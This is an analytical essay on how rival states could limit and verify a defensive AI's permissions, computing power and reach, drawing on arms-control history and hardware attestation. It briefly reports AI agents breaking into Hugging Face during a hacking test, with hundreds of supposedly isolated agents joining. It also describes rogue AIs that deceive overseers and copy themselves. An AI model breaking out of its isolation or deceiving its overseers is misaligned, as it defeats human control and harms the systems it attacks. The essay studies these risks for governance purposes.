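# Verifiable limits on defensive AI systems: permissions, computing power and reach

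## The defender, its rival and the rogue AI

A defender AI is an AI system that a state or company deploys to detect, block or disable hostile AI systems. Its most worrying targets are rogue AIs, systems that act outside any legitimate operator's control and that no agreement binds. A defender strong enough to beat them would also alarm other states. A rival is a state or bloc that fears the defender's owner will turn it against them and assumes the owner may cheat, so it has no reason to trust the label "defender". The owner could answer this fear by limiting what the defender may do, how much computing power it runs on and where it can act, and by letting the rival check those limits. It is an open question whether such checks can work against an owner acting in bad faith, and how the limits would affect the defence.

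### What a defender AI would do

Most of a defender's work would be ordinary computer security at machine speed. It would search software for flaws that let intruders in and write patches to fix them. If it found a machine that an intruder controlled, it would isolate that machine by cutting its network connections, so that nothing running there could spread. It would also disable hostile agents (AI programs that carry out long chains of actions by themselves), for instance by stopping their processes or cancelling the stolen passwords they rely on.

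Speed is the main reason for handing this work to a machine. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* covers an alert of 30 November 2026 from CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, about attackers who use AI agents against government networks. The article also cites research by the security firm Elastic, which found that intruders used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. People, not rogue AIs, direct those attacks, but a human security team would have the same eight minutes to respond in either case.

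An attacker can use every one of the defender's skills. To patch a flaw, one must first find it, and whoever has found it can exploit it until the patch is in place. The offensive and defensive tools "are the same tools", in the words of *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, protect and test software. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on how to give defenders better AI than attackers get, uses automated penetration testing as its example. In such a test, a system attacks a network to expose its weak points. The network's owner can use the results to fix those points, but an intruder could run the same program to find a way in. Similarly, a command that isolates an infected server from the network can also isolate a healthy one, which is an attack if that server helps run another country's power grid.

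Patching may also lag behind finding. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI security systems found 77% of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). On those figures, about one in five of the flaws that the AI found stayed open, and an open flaw that only its finder knows about is especially useful to an attacker.

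Two companies released precursors of a defender AI to restricted groups of users in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic gave a group of technology and security firms access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that the company worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely and wanted defenders to have it first. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the model's security skill to its general coding skill, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find and fix flaws in it. According to unnamed sources in DiMolfetta's (2026) *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, CISA also had access by June but still lacked clear guidance from the White House.

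OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, offers approved users models with fewer safeguards. One of them is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained further to find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests in an internal test, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. So a model that almost always refuses and one that almost always complies can come from the same base model and run on the same chips. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the kernel (the core) of one popular operating system that could give an intruder higher privileges. OpenAI says it is working with partners to get such flaws fixed. Until they are, the list used to plan repairs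 could also help an attacker who obtained it.

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, with stricter guardrails against misuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). NATO is among the customers for OpenAI's cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says the purpose is to protect allied networks. It also describes an exercise named Crossed Swords, held in November (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*), in which participants used Daybreak to build and deploy AI agents "for cyber operations". This doesn't show that NATO has aggressive plans, but a government outside the alliance could read OpenAI's description and reasonably wonder what kind of operations the agents were for. People still direct all of these systems, so none is a defender AI in the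 full sense.

The rogue AI is the more speculative figure. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes it as a possible new class of threat actor that would have the speed and reach of software and might be impossible to deter or threaten. The paper starts from abilities that researchers have observed separately in large models, including deceiving overseers and early signs of self-copying, and infers from them that a rogue AI could threaten a state. AI agents have already acted against real systems without authorization. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that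 about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack.

### The security dilemma

A rival may fear a system even if its owner sincerely wants it for protection. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the now-standard explanation in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Inside a country, a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Between states, no authority enforces promises, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma. His example was the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large threatened any state with a coast, a merchant marine or colonies. Germany would have faced that threat even if Britain had wanted only safe trade.

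Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. He divided this into whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking force, and whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces already in hand. The second is whether an observer can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones, a property that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have since developed under the name of distinguishability. Combining the two variables gave Jervis four possible worlds.

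| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: protecting oneself means menacing others, and striking first pays | The dilemma remains, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

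Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, because statesmen believed that the attacker had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive preparations. He thought most of history resembled the world in which offensive and defensive postures look alike but defence is easier than attack.

Nobody has settled whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage in cyber conflict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open, with the answer depending partly on choices about who gets access to models. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites work suggesting that agents will help attackers more, since attackers can now go after small, obscure systems that were once not worth the labour. Attackers have also long had the advantage of needing only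 one open flaw, while a defender who wants a guarantee has to close them all. The paper's remedy of teaching agents to hack makes the rival's problem worse, because if good defence requires offensive skill, an owner with purely protective aims will build something that looks like a weapon.

The evidence so far suggests that observers cannot tell defensive AI from offensive AI. GPT-5.6-Cyber finds flaws so that people can fix them, but it also builds the attacks that prove the flaws are real. That puts defender AIs in the top row of the table, and possibly in its worse cell. Jervis quotes the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who thought that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis granted that no simple definition would work, but he held that some forces are clearly one or the other. A line of forts with fixed guns, for example, is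 defensive because it cannot occupy anyone's territory.

Jervis argued that an advantage for the defence can only soften the security dilemma, while a visible difference between offensive and defensive forces comes close to abolishing it. An owner who wants to calm a rival therefore has most to gain by making that difference visible. If the system itself does not show it, the owner has to use something around the system that does.

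### Three kinds of limit

Jervis mentions in passing one attempt to restrict a weapon that could be used for both attack and defence so that it served only for defence. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could fire on a pursuer but could not start a fight. The guns were ordinary, and only their position made them defensive. Jervis doubted that this approach would work for more common weapons. Limits on a defender AI's permissions, computing power and reach are a bet that it will work for software.

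An owner can limit a defensive system's action space, the set of operations it is able and permitted to carry out. A defender that can read code and install patches but cannot run an exploit on a live machine has a smaller action space than one that can do all three.

An owner can limit computing power by capping how many chips the system runs on or how much calculation they perform. If the cap is only slightly above what the owner needs to guard its own networks, little computing power should be left for a campaign against someone else. But how much computing an attack needs relative to defence is a guess, and if a few chips are enough for a damaging attack, the cap offers little reassurance.

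An owner can also limit reach, meaning the places and networks in which the system's actions can take effect. Limits on reach have the longest history in arms control. Jervis cites a committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference who thought that armaments unable to move under their own power could only defend a state's territory. He also warned that limited mobility is ambiguous, since short-range aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles can cover an advancing army. Software is even more ambiguous because an AI system, unlike a fort, can act across a border through any network connection its owner leaves open.

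Companies already use such limits for their own purposes. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to specify which systems and actions are authorized, and to run the work in closed-off environments. These measures protect the customer against the agent's mistakes and misbehaviour, but they give a foreign government nothing to inspect. OpenAI's identity checks and legal attestations don't help a foreign government either, because they reassure only people who already trust OpenAI.

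### State A, State B and a rogue

In a hypothetical case, State A runs a defender AI on 10,000 AI chips, the specialised processors that run large models, in two data centres whose locations A has disclosed. The defender may act only on A's domestic networks, where it may only scan machines for flaws and intruders, patch software, and isolate machines. State B, A's rival, suspects that A has more chips elsewhere, that the defender has more abilities than A admits, or that it is already inside B's networks. A rogue AI is also running on hidden machines, and neither state knows where all of them are.

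By accepting the limits, A has given up some of its ability to stop the rogue. When the rogue breaks into a hospital in A, the defender can find the compromised computers, disconnect them and fix the vulnerability, but it cannot follow the connection back to a server abroad and shut the rogue down there. The rogue is not bound by any agreement, and if it learns of the defender's limits, it may be able to plan around them.

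A might therefore have honest reasons to want looser limits. Jervis listed conditions under which a peaceful state will still seek offensive arms, and two of them apply here: the offence may have so large an advantage that purely defensive forces cost too much, or the state may need to retake territory it lost in the opening stage of a war. In A's case, the lost territory would be servers that the rogue has captured. But B cannot tell from the request alone whether A wants looser limits to fight the rogue or to attack B.

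Now suppose that A's government announces that its defender works only inside A, so B has nothing to fear. That one sentence contains four claims:

- The limit exists.
- The defender obeys it.
- B can confirm that the defender obeys it.
- Confirming it reassures B.

A's engineers may have written the rule and set up the defender to follow it, but the defender may still break it because the setup is faulty or the model finds a route that nobody foresaw. Even if the defender obeys perfectly and A's staff know this from their own logs, B cannot see those logs and would suspect forgery if A sent them. Evidence that satisfies A's engineers is therefore not enough for B, which also has to judge whether A is honest.

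Confirmation also doesn't settle whether B will feel safe. B's inspectors might count the chips in both data centres, find exactly 10,000, and still worry about a third data centre or about what A could do the week after they leave. B might even accept that the defender will never touch its networks and still dislike what it does for A. Jervis repeats a story from Churchill about the German foreign minister, who said in 1936 that once Germany had finished its western fortifications and the countries of Central Europe realised that France could not enter German territory, they would start to feel very differently about their foreign policies. The forts could not move, but they worried Germany's neighbours because a Germany safe in the west would be freer to act in the east. A State A that no longer feared retaliation against its own networks would likewise be freer to act.

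## What a suspicious rival would need to check

State A's announcement that its defender works only at home is of little use to State B until the two agree on what confirming it would involve. To say that A's limit "is verified" could mean any of four things, and A could satisfy one of them while cheating on another:

- Obedience: the declared system keeps to the limit.
- Completeness: A has no second system that it has not declared.
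- Durability: the limit will still hold tomorrow.
- Secrecy: the check reveals nothing that B could use in an attack.

B at least knows where to look when testing whether the defender obeys its limits. Its inspectors can investigate what the chips in A's two declared data centres are running and which commands the defender has sent to which machines. This is technically hard because A controls the records, but the job is finite and both states know the system exists.

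An inspection can confirm only that the limit was in place at the time, and A could rewrite the defensive system's permissions that same night. B therefore also needs to know how long A would take to remove the limit, and whether B would notice in time to protect itself.

The secrecy test protects A, but it matters to B too, because A will refuse any check that fails it. To confirm that the defender only scans, patches and isolates, B might ask for its activity logs. Those logs would name machines in A's hospitals and power stations, along with unfixed flaws the defender had found, which would give B something close to a plan of attack.

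### Proving that there is no second system

Completeness is the hardest test because B must establish that A has no undeclared system outside the limits. A trained model is a file that A can copy. An unrestricted copy of the defender could run in an intelligence agency's basement, on chips that a front company rents abroad, or at an ally's data centre. One such copy would make the limit worthless, and B cannot rule it out by studying the declared system. If A planned to cheat, it would keep the declared system within the limits and do the forbidden work elsewhere, so even a perfect result on obedience should barely change B's confidence in completeness.

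Suppose B's analysts list 1,000 buildings in A that could house a second defender, and B thinks it 50% likely that A is using one of them. Inspectors visit 100 of the buildings at random and find nothing. If A did have a hidden site, they had only a one-in-ten chance of finding it, so B should now put the likelihood at about 47%. After 900 empty buildings, B should still put it at about 9%. Even these estimates assume that the list is complete, that A cannot move the chips ahead of the inspectors, and that A has no hidden site abroad.

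B could do better by searching the most likely places first. But those are military bases and intelligence agencies, which A least wants B to see, so a more thorough check would do less to protect A's secrets.

### How much inspection two enemies can accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a formal model of this conflict. Two states that agreed not to arm would both save money, yet such agreements are rare. They think fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state can always remove that fear by letting the other side inspect it. A full explanation must also cover why states refuse to be that open.

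In the model, two states bargain repeatedly over disputed issues. State A may arm, which in the defender's case means secretly building an unrestricted second system, and state B may monitor it. (The paper uses the letters the other way round.) In each round B either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up. A decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to invest in arms. An investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If A invests, B detects it with probability τ, which is higher when A is open. Once armed, A can demand a better settlement, so without a deal A will invest, and B may respond with war or an arms race.

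A deal would save both states those costs. Let *S* be what the two gain together from keeping the deal rather than letting it collapse. Let *G* be how much better off A is with the new arms in hand than if B catches and punishes it, and let δ, a number below 1, be the weight that both states give to the next round. A stays honest only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

The right-hand side is A's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from one round of cheating minus its cost. The left-hand side is the largest reward B could offer for honesty, multiplied by the chance that A would lose it by cheating. A loses the reward if the investment succeeds, because everyone then sees the new arms, or if it fails and B detects the attempt. The transparency requirement is the lowest τ that satisfies the condition.

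With invented values of δ = 0.99, *S* = 20, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, B needs to detect only about 6% of attempts if A's attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding in each round, but about 36% if the chance is 30%. So if A can build its second defender three times as fast, the share of attempts B needs to detect rises more than sixfold.

Sometimes B's own spies and satellites are good enough to meet the requirement, and Coe and Vaynman call the result a closed deal. Otherwise A has to admit inspectors or hand over information, which makes it an open deal. (In an open deal *S* and *G* may shift too, because B could punish A while it still has the advantage of access.) An open deal also has to meet a security requirement. Inspectors may learn things that would help B in a conflict, so let *W*(τ) be what B could expect from a conflict when A is open enough to give a detection rate of τ. Let *N* be what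 A could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and *V* what A would get if it tried to arm and failed after the deal had ended. The requirement is

1 + δ*W*(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute over all future rounds, with each round worth 1. The left-hand side is the current round plus what each state could get by leaving the deal. B could exploit what its inspectors have learned, and A could expel them and try to arm. If leaving is worth more to the two states combined than the total they have to share, no division can keep both in the deal.

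The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum for τ, and the security requirement sets a maximum. If *W*(τ) rises steeply enough, the maximum falls below the minimum and no level of inspection works, because any inspection thorough enough to satisfy B is too dangerous for A. This can happen even when both states would be better off with a deal. If inspection gave B no advantage, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was for A to cheat, so bad faith alone does not make verification hopeless.

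A defender AI does badly on both counts. If A can copy a model and start it quickly, λ is high, and if the copy could do serious damage, so is *G*. The logs, software and buildings that B would want to see also contain a lot that would help B attack. Coe and Vaynman expected warships to be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar effect. They also note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a little cheating changes less when the limit is a hundred. By the same reasoning, B could worry less about completeness if its defences could survive a small hidden system. The model has only two players, though, so it leaves out the risk that what B's inspectors learn will reach the rogue.

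### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods, of which Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is closest to B's problem. Iraq suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States still invaded in 2003, largely to end them. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the Gulf War, and outsiders learned of some later concealment only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. After that, finding nothing could not reassure anyone. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding things, and in 2002 they concluded almost entirely from presumption that the programmes were still running.

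The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that inspections could never have proved that Iraq had no hidden weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman counter that enough inspectors, stationed permanently at every possible site, could have proved it, and that the Iraq Survey Group did roughly that at modest cost after the invasion. In their account, the obstacle was the risk to Saddam's safety. The office in charge of concealing the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard, and the palaces where he lived were large enough to hide weapons work. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

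The Survey Group worked in a country whose government had already fallen, so its success is less encouraging than it sounds. The more useful lesson for A and B is that B would learn very little if A kept inspectors out of its intelligence headquarters, because A would refuse whether or not it was cheating.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft were harder to track because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, and even the French, who were inclined to be strict with Germany, admitted that Allied supervision there had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously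 low and its safety depended on keeping that secret. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A might likewise refuse to show B its defender because the defender is weaker than A has let people believe.

Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, which would have made any violation obvious. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on all large data centres, which would make checking far easier but harm the civilian economy.

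In the Cold War, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement. Intermediate-range missiles moved around on launchers, so satellites could miss them. From 1980 to 1983 the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. The second round of negotiations, from 1985 to 1987, succeeded with a narrower scheme. Inspectors would have access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides understood that some cheating could go undetected, but the scheme was enough for them to conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces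 (INF) Treaty. It is the best precedent for a designer who hopes to build an instrument that can verify compliance while exposing fewer secrets.

The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries. That figure includes everything the states spent in any race where the trade-off appeared at some point, so it is much larger than the amount the trade-off caused. The evidence is also largely what officials said they feared, but the same fear appears in documents from very different governments and, in Saddam's case, on captured tapes of private meetings.

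### Where a defender AI falls

The warships and aircraft suggest that some technologies are inherently harder to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain the difference by two properties, distinguishability and integration. They define distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, whereas Jervis was concerned with telling offence from defence. Distinguishability depends on factors such as size and shape, whether military and civilian versions are made on the same production line, and whether armed forces deploy the technology in recognisable ways. Monitors have to look more closely at technologies that are less distinguishable. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector will come across.

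| | Niche technology | Ubiquitous technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and naval vessels: agreements possible if monitoring is not very intrusive |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements need intensive inspections, which states can accept | Cyber weapons, drones, space systems: the "dead zone" |

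Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 technologies, which they take to cover the main weapons of the modern era, and used case studies to trace how each property affected negotiations. In the dead zone, a monitor has to look closely but the inspected state cannot risk letting it. States failed to reach agreement on almost all of the technologies there. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons. Even a harmless net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a device for bringing down satellites. The ratings are judgements, and a researcher who knows that talks failed may be readier to call the technology hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe also don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome. But the dead zone has so few exceptions that anyone hoping to negotiate over a technology that belongs there should be worried.

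A defender AI, considered as software, does belong there. It has no size or shape, and it is developed in much the same way as a commercial model, as with GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is also highly integrated, since A's defender works inside hospitals, banks and power stations, and an inspector who checked it everywhere it runs would see inside all of them. The only property A can still change is deployment. A defender that visibly could not reach B's networks would be easier to tell apart from a weapon, even if the two had identical code.

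### Whether visible hardware changes the answer

The software may be in the dead zone, but the hardware it runs on is much easier to see. A large cluster of AI chips fills a building, needs a great deal of electricity and cooling, and depends on a small number of suppliers. On these grounds, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some of them with existing hardware.

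An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, accepts that data centres are visible but doubts that this is enough to verify limits on computing power. It considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work.

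Better analysis strengthens both effects. A program that can spot a forbidden training run in usage data can also use that data to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how often its chips break down. The inspected state also has to consider future programs, since its rival can store the data and analyse it again years later. In A's case, a record of how busy the defender's chips were might show B when A was under attack and how much spare capacity it had.

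As a remedy, the article proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring channel separates the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state can confirm what the channel collected and passed on. The sensor at the missile factory did something similar. Whether anyone can do the same for AI data centres against a hostile state is still conjecture, as War on the Rocks concedes.

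Large groups of chips are also easier to see than small ones. The agreement in the article is about training, which for the most advanced models takes thousands of chips in one place. A's second defender would already be trained, and A could spread copies of it over many ordinary sites. Being able to see hardware therefore helps B less if a dangerous copy needs few chips, or if B is bad at finding data centres that A has tried to hide.

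Instruments will not remove all doubt, so somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, but instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements rather than seismological ones. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

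### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not agreed on a limit on AI that either could inspect. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at their first formal talks on AI, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

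Talks resumed in 2026, after the debut of Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. He said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Presidents Trump and Xi held a summit days later, and the White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

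The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warnings about dangerous incidents. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That would cover a defensive AI system that entered systems across the border. But both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. On 10 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said that work on the channel was under way and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that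 neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Because this agreement restricts what military AI may do, it is the nearest thing yet to limits on a defender's permissions. But it has all the weaknesses of A's announcement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains it. Nobody has described how either side would check it.

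The incident channel doesn't pass any of the four tests either, but its purpose is more modest. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two countries would have to admit that they share vulnerabilities, but would not have to trust each other first. If A's defender broke into a hospital in B by accident, a quick message could stop B from retaliating before it had the facts. B would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since A would send the same one if it had attacked on purpose. The channel also works only if someone answers. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

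Researchers from the United States and China have gone further than their governments. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that another country could check. They group the methods for checking these claims into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more research and testing.

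For State A, oversight could mean admitting inspectors to the two data centres and letting them question the engineers. This would help B check obedience, but it would compromise A's secrecy more than the other approaches. Proof could mean using cryptography to show that the defender had stayed within its permissions. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay on Tsinghua University's website, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its data. If that holds up against a hostile state, A could meet the obedience and secrecy tests together, which is rarely possible with inspectors. But A would not submit proofs for a hidden defender, so B would have to look for one through infrastructure, by tracking the chips, power and buildings that any second system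 needs.

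## How hardware attestation works and whom it requires the rival to trust

State A's most direct proof could come from the chips in its own data centres. Attestation is a signed statement, produced by a hardware component, of its identity, its location or the software it is running, and companies already use it. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, processors and network chips can already show an outsider that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, runs a program inside a sealed-off part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, and lets the outsider verify which code is running there.

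These features reassure customers who trust the chip's manufacturer. State B would rely on them to detect violations by the chip's owner, which is much harder.

### One exchange between B and a chip

Attestation combines two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. To make a digital signature, a chip signs a message with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that secret key without learning the secret key.

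*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware, reports that in Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, the manufacturer fuses the keys onto the chip. When the chip starts, a procedure called secure boot checks that its firmware (its lowest-level software) carries the right signature. Engineers call this starting point the root of trust, because every later check depends on it.

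Suppose states A and B have agreed that the defender will run as version 12 of a program that can only scan, patch and isolate machines. Both states have computed the program's hash, which begins with 9c41, and put it on a list of permitted software. B now wants to check one of A's 10,000 chips.

1. As the chip loads its software, it computes a hash of that software and stores the result where the software cannot alter it. This result is the measurement.
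2. B picks a random number, say 48213 (a real one would be far longer), and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
3. The chip puts the number and the measurement into one message and signs it with its secret key.
4. B looks up the public key in the manufacturer's records, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and uses it to check the signature.
5. B confirms that the message contains 48213 and that the measurement matches the hash on the list.

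Without the random number, A could record a genuine reply on Monday, load a different program on Tuesday and send Monday's reply again. If A had changed even one line of version 12, the measurement would not match.

When everything matches, B knows that someone holding that key signed the measurement after B sent its number. If the key has never left the chip and the chip measured its software correctly, then a genuine chip had loaded version 12. The exchange protects A's secrets well, because B learns this without entering the building or seeing any logs from A's hospitals.

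Attestation provides only limited evidence of obedience. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does, so B (or someone B trusts) must have read and understood version 12 beforehand. The defender's model weights are a bigger problem. A could put their hash on the list without revealing them, and B could then confirm that A had not swapped the model for another. But B would still not know how the model behaves, and even A's engineers could not work that out just by reading its billions of weights. The measurement also describes the software only at the moment of loading. If someone later exploits a flaw in version 12 to change what it does, the measurement stays the same.

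Each reply covers one chip at one moment. B can repeat the exchange with the other 9,999 chips at times A can't predict, but it can't challenge a chip it doesn't know about, so attestation doesn't help establish completeness. A plain reply also doesn't show where the chip is, which requires a separate check.

### Whom B has to trust

B cannot tell from the reply whether the key has stayed in the chip or whether the chip measured its software correctly. For that it has to rely on at least four parties:

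- The designer could leave a hidden flaw that lets A load one program and report another.
- The manufacturer could alter the chip during production or keep a copy of its secret key.
- The keeper of the root keys, which certify that a chip's own key is genuine, could certify a fake chip that signs whatever A wants.
- Whoever has physical access to the chip could try to extract its key or interfere with the measurement.

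If A's chips come from A's own industry, its government might order the first three to cooperate, and A itself has the physical access. If A bought the chips from B's industry instead, A would have to worry that B had built in a way to spy on the defender or switch it off.

Commercial attestation, by contrast, assumes that the owner wants its chips to be secure. A cloud company does, because secure chips attract customers, who would leave if they caught it tampering. Confidential computing does protect a customer's data from the company that owns the machine, but the usual worry is a dishonest employee or an intruder. A is a state with its own laboratories, and it can practise on as many spare chips as it likes before touching one that B is watching. People with physical access have defeated commercial protections of this kind before, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*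 (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) accepts that secure boot does not fully resist such attacks.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states would ever accept commercial attestation, because they would have to trust a company to resist both foreign governments and its own. By his account, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a malicious factory can alter a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would probably miss.

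Ansari thinks the right standard for chips is the one nuclear inspectors use, that tampering should leave evidence, and not that tampering should be impossible. Someone can still open a container that an inspector has sealed, but the broken seal shows that they did. This standard is sensible for catching a state that wants to cheat in secret, but it is less reassuring if the state no longer cares whether anyone notices.

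### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

The most developed proposal for a chip that could serve rival states is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first part.

In this design, each AI chip and its memory sit inside a sealed box called the secure enclosure. The box also contains a second, simpler computer called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world go through this processor, which can sign claims about the chip's work with a secret key. If sensors detect someone trying to get into the box, the system erases the key, and the guarantee processor can no longer sign anything.

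This would let B ask whether the chip had run anything except version 12 since June, while ordinary attestation would only show what it had loaded at noon. The guarantee processors in A's two data centres could also combine their records into a single claim about all 10,000 chips without showing B the work itself. But a guarantee processor can only record what the defender computed. It cannot observe the machine at the other end of the connection, which might be in A or in B.

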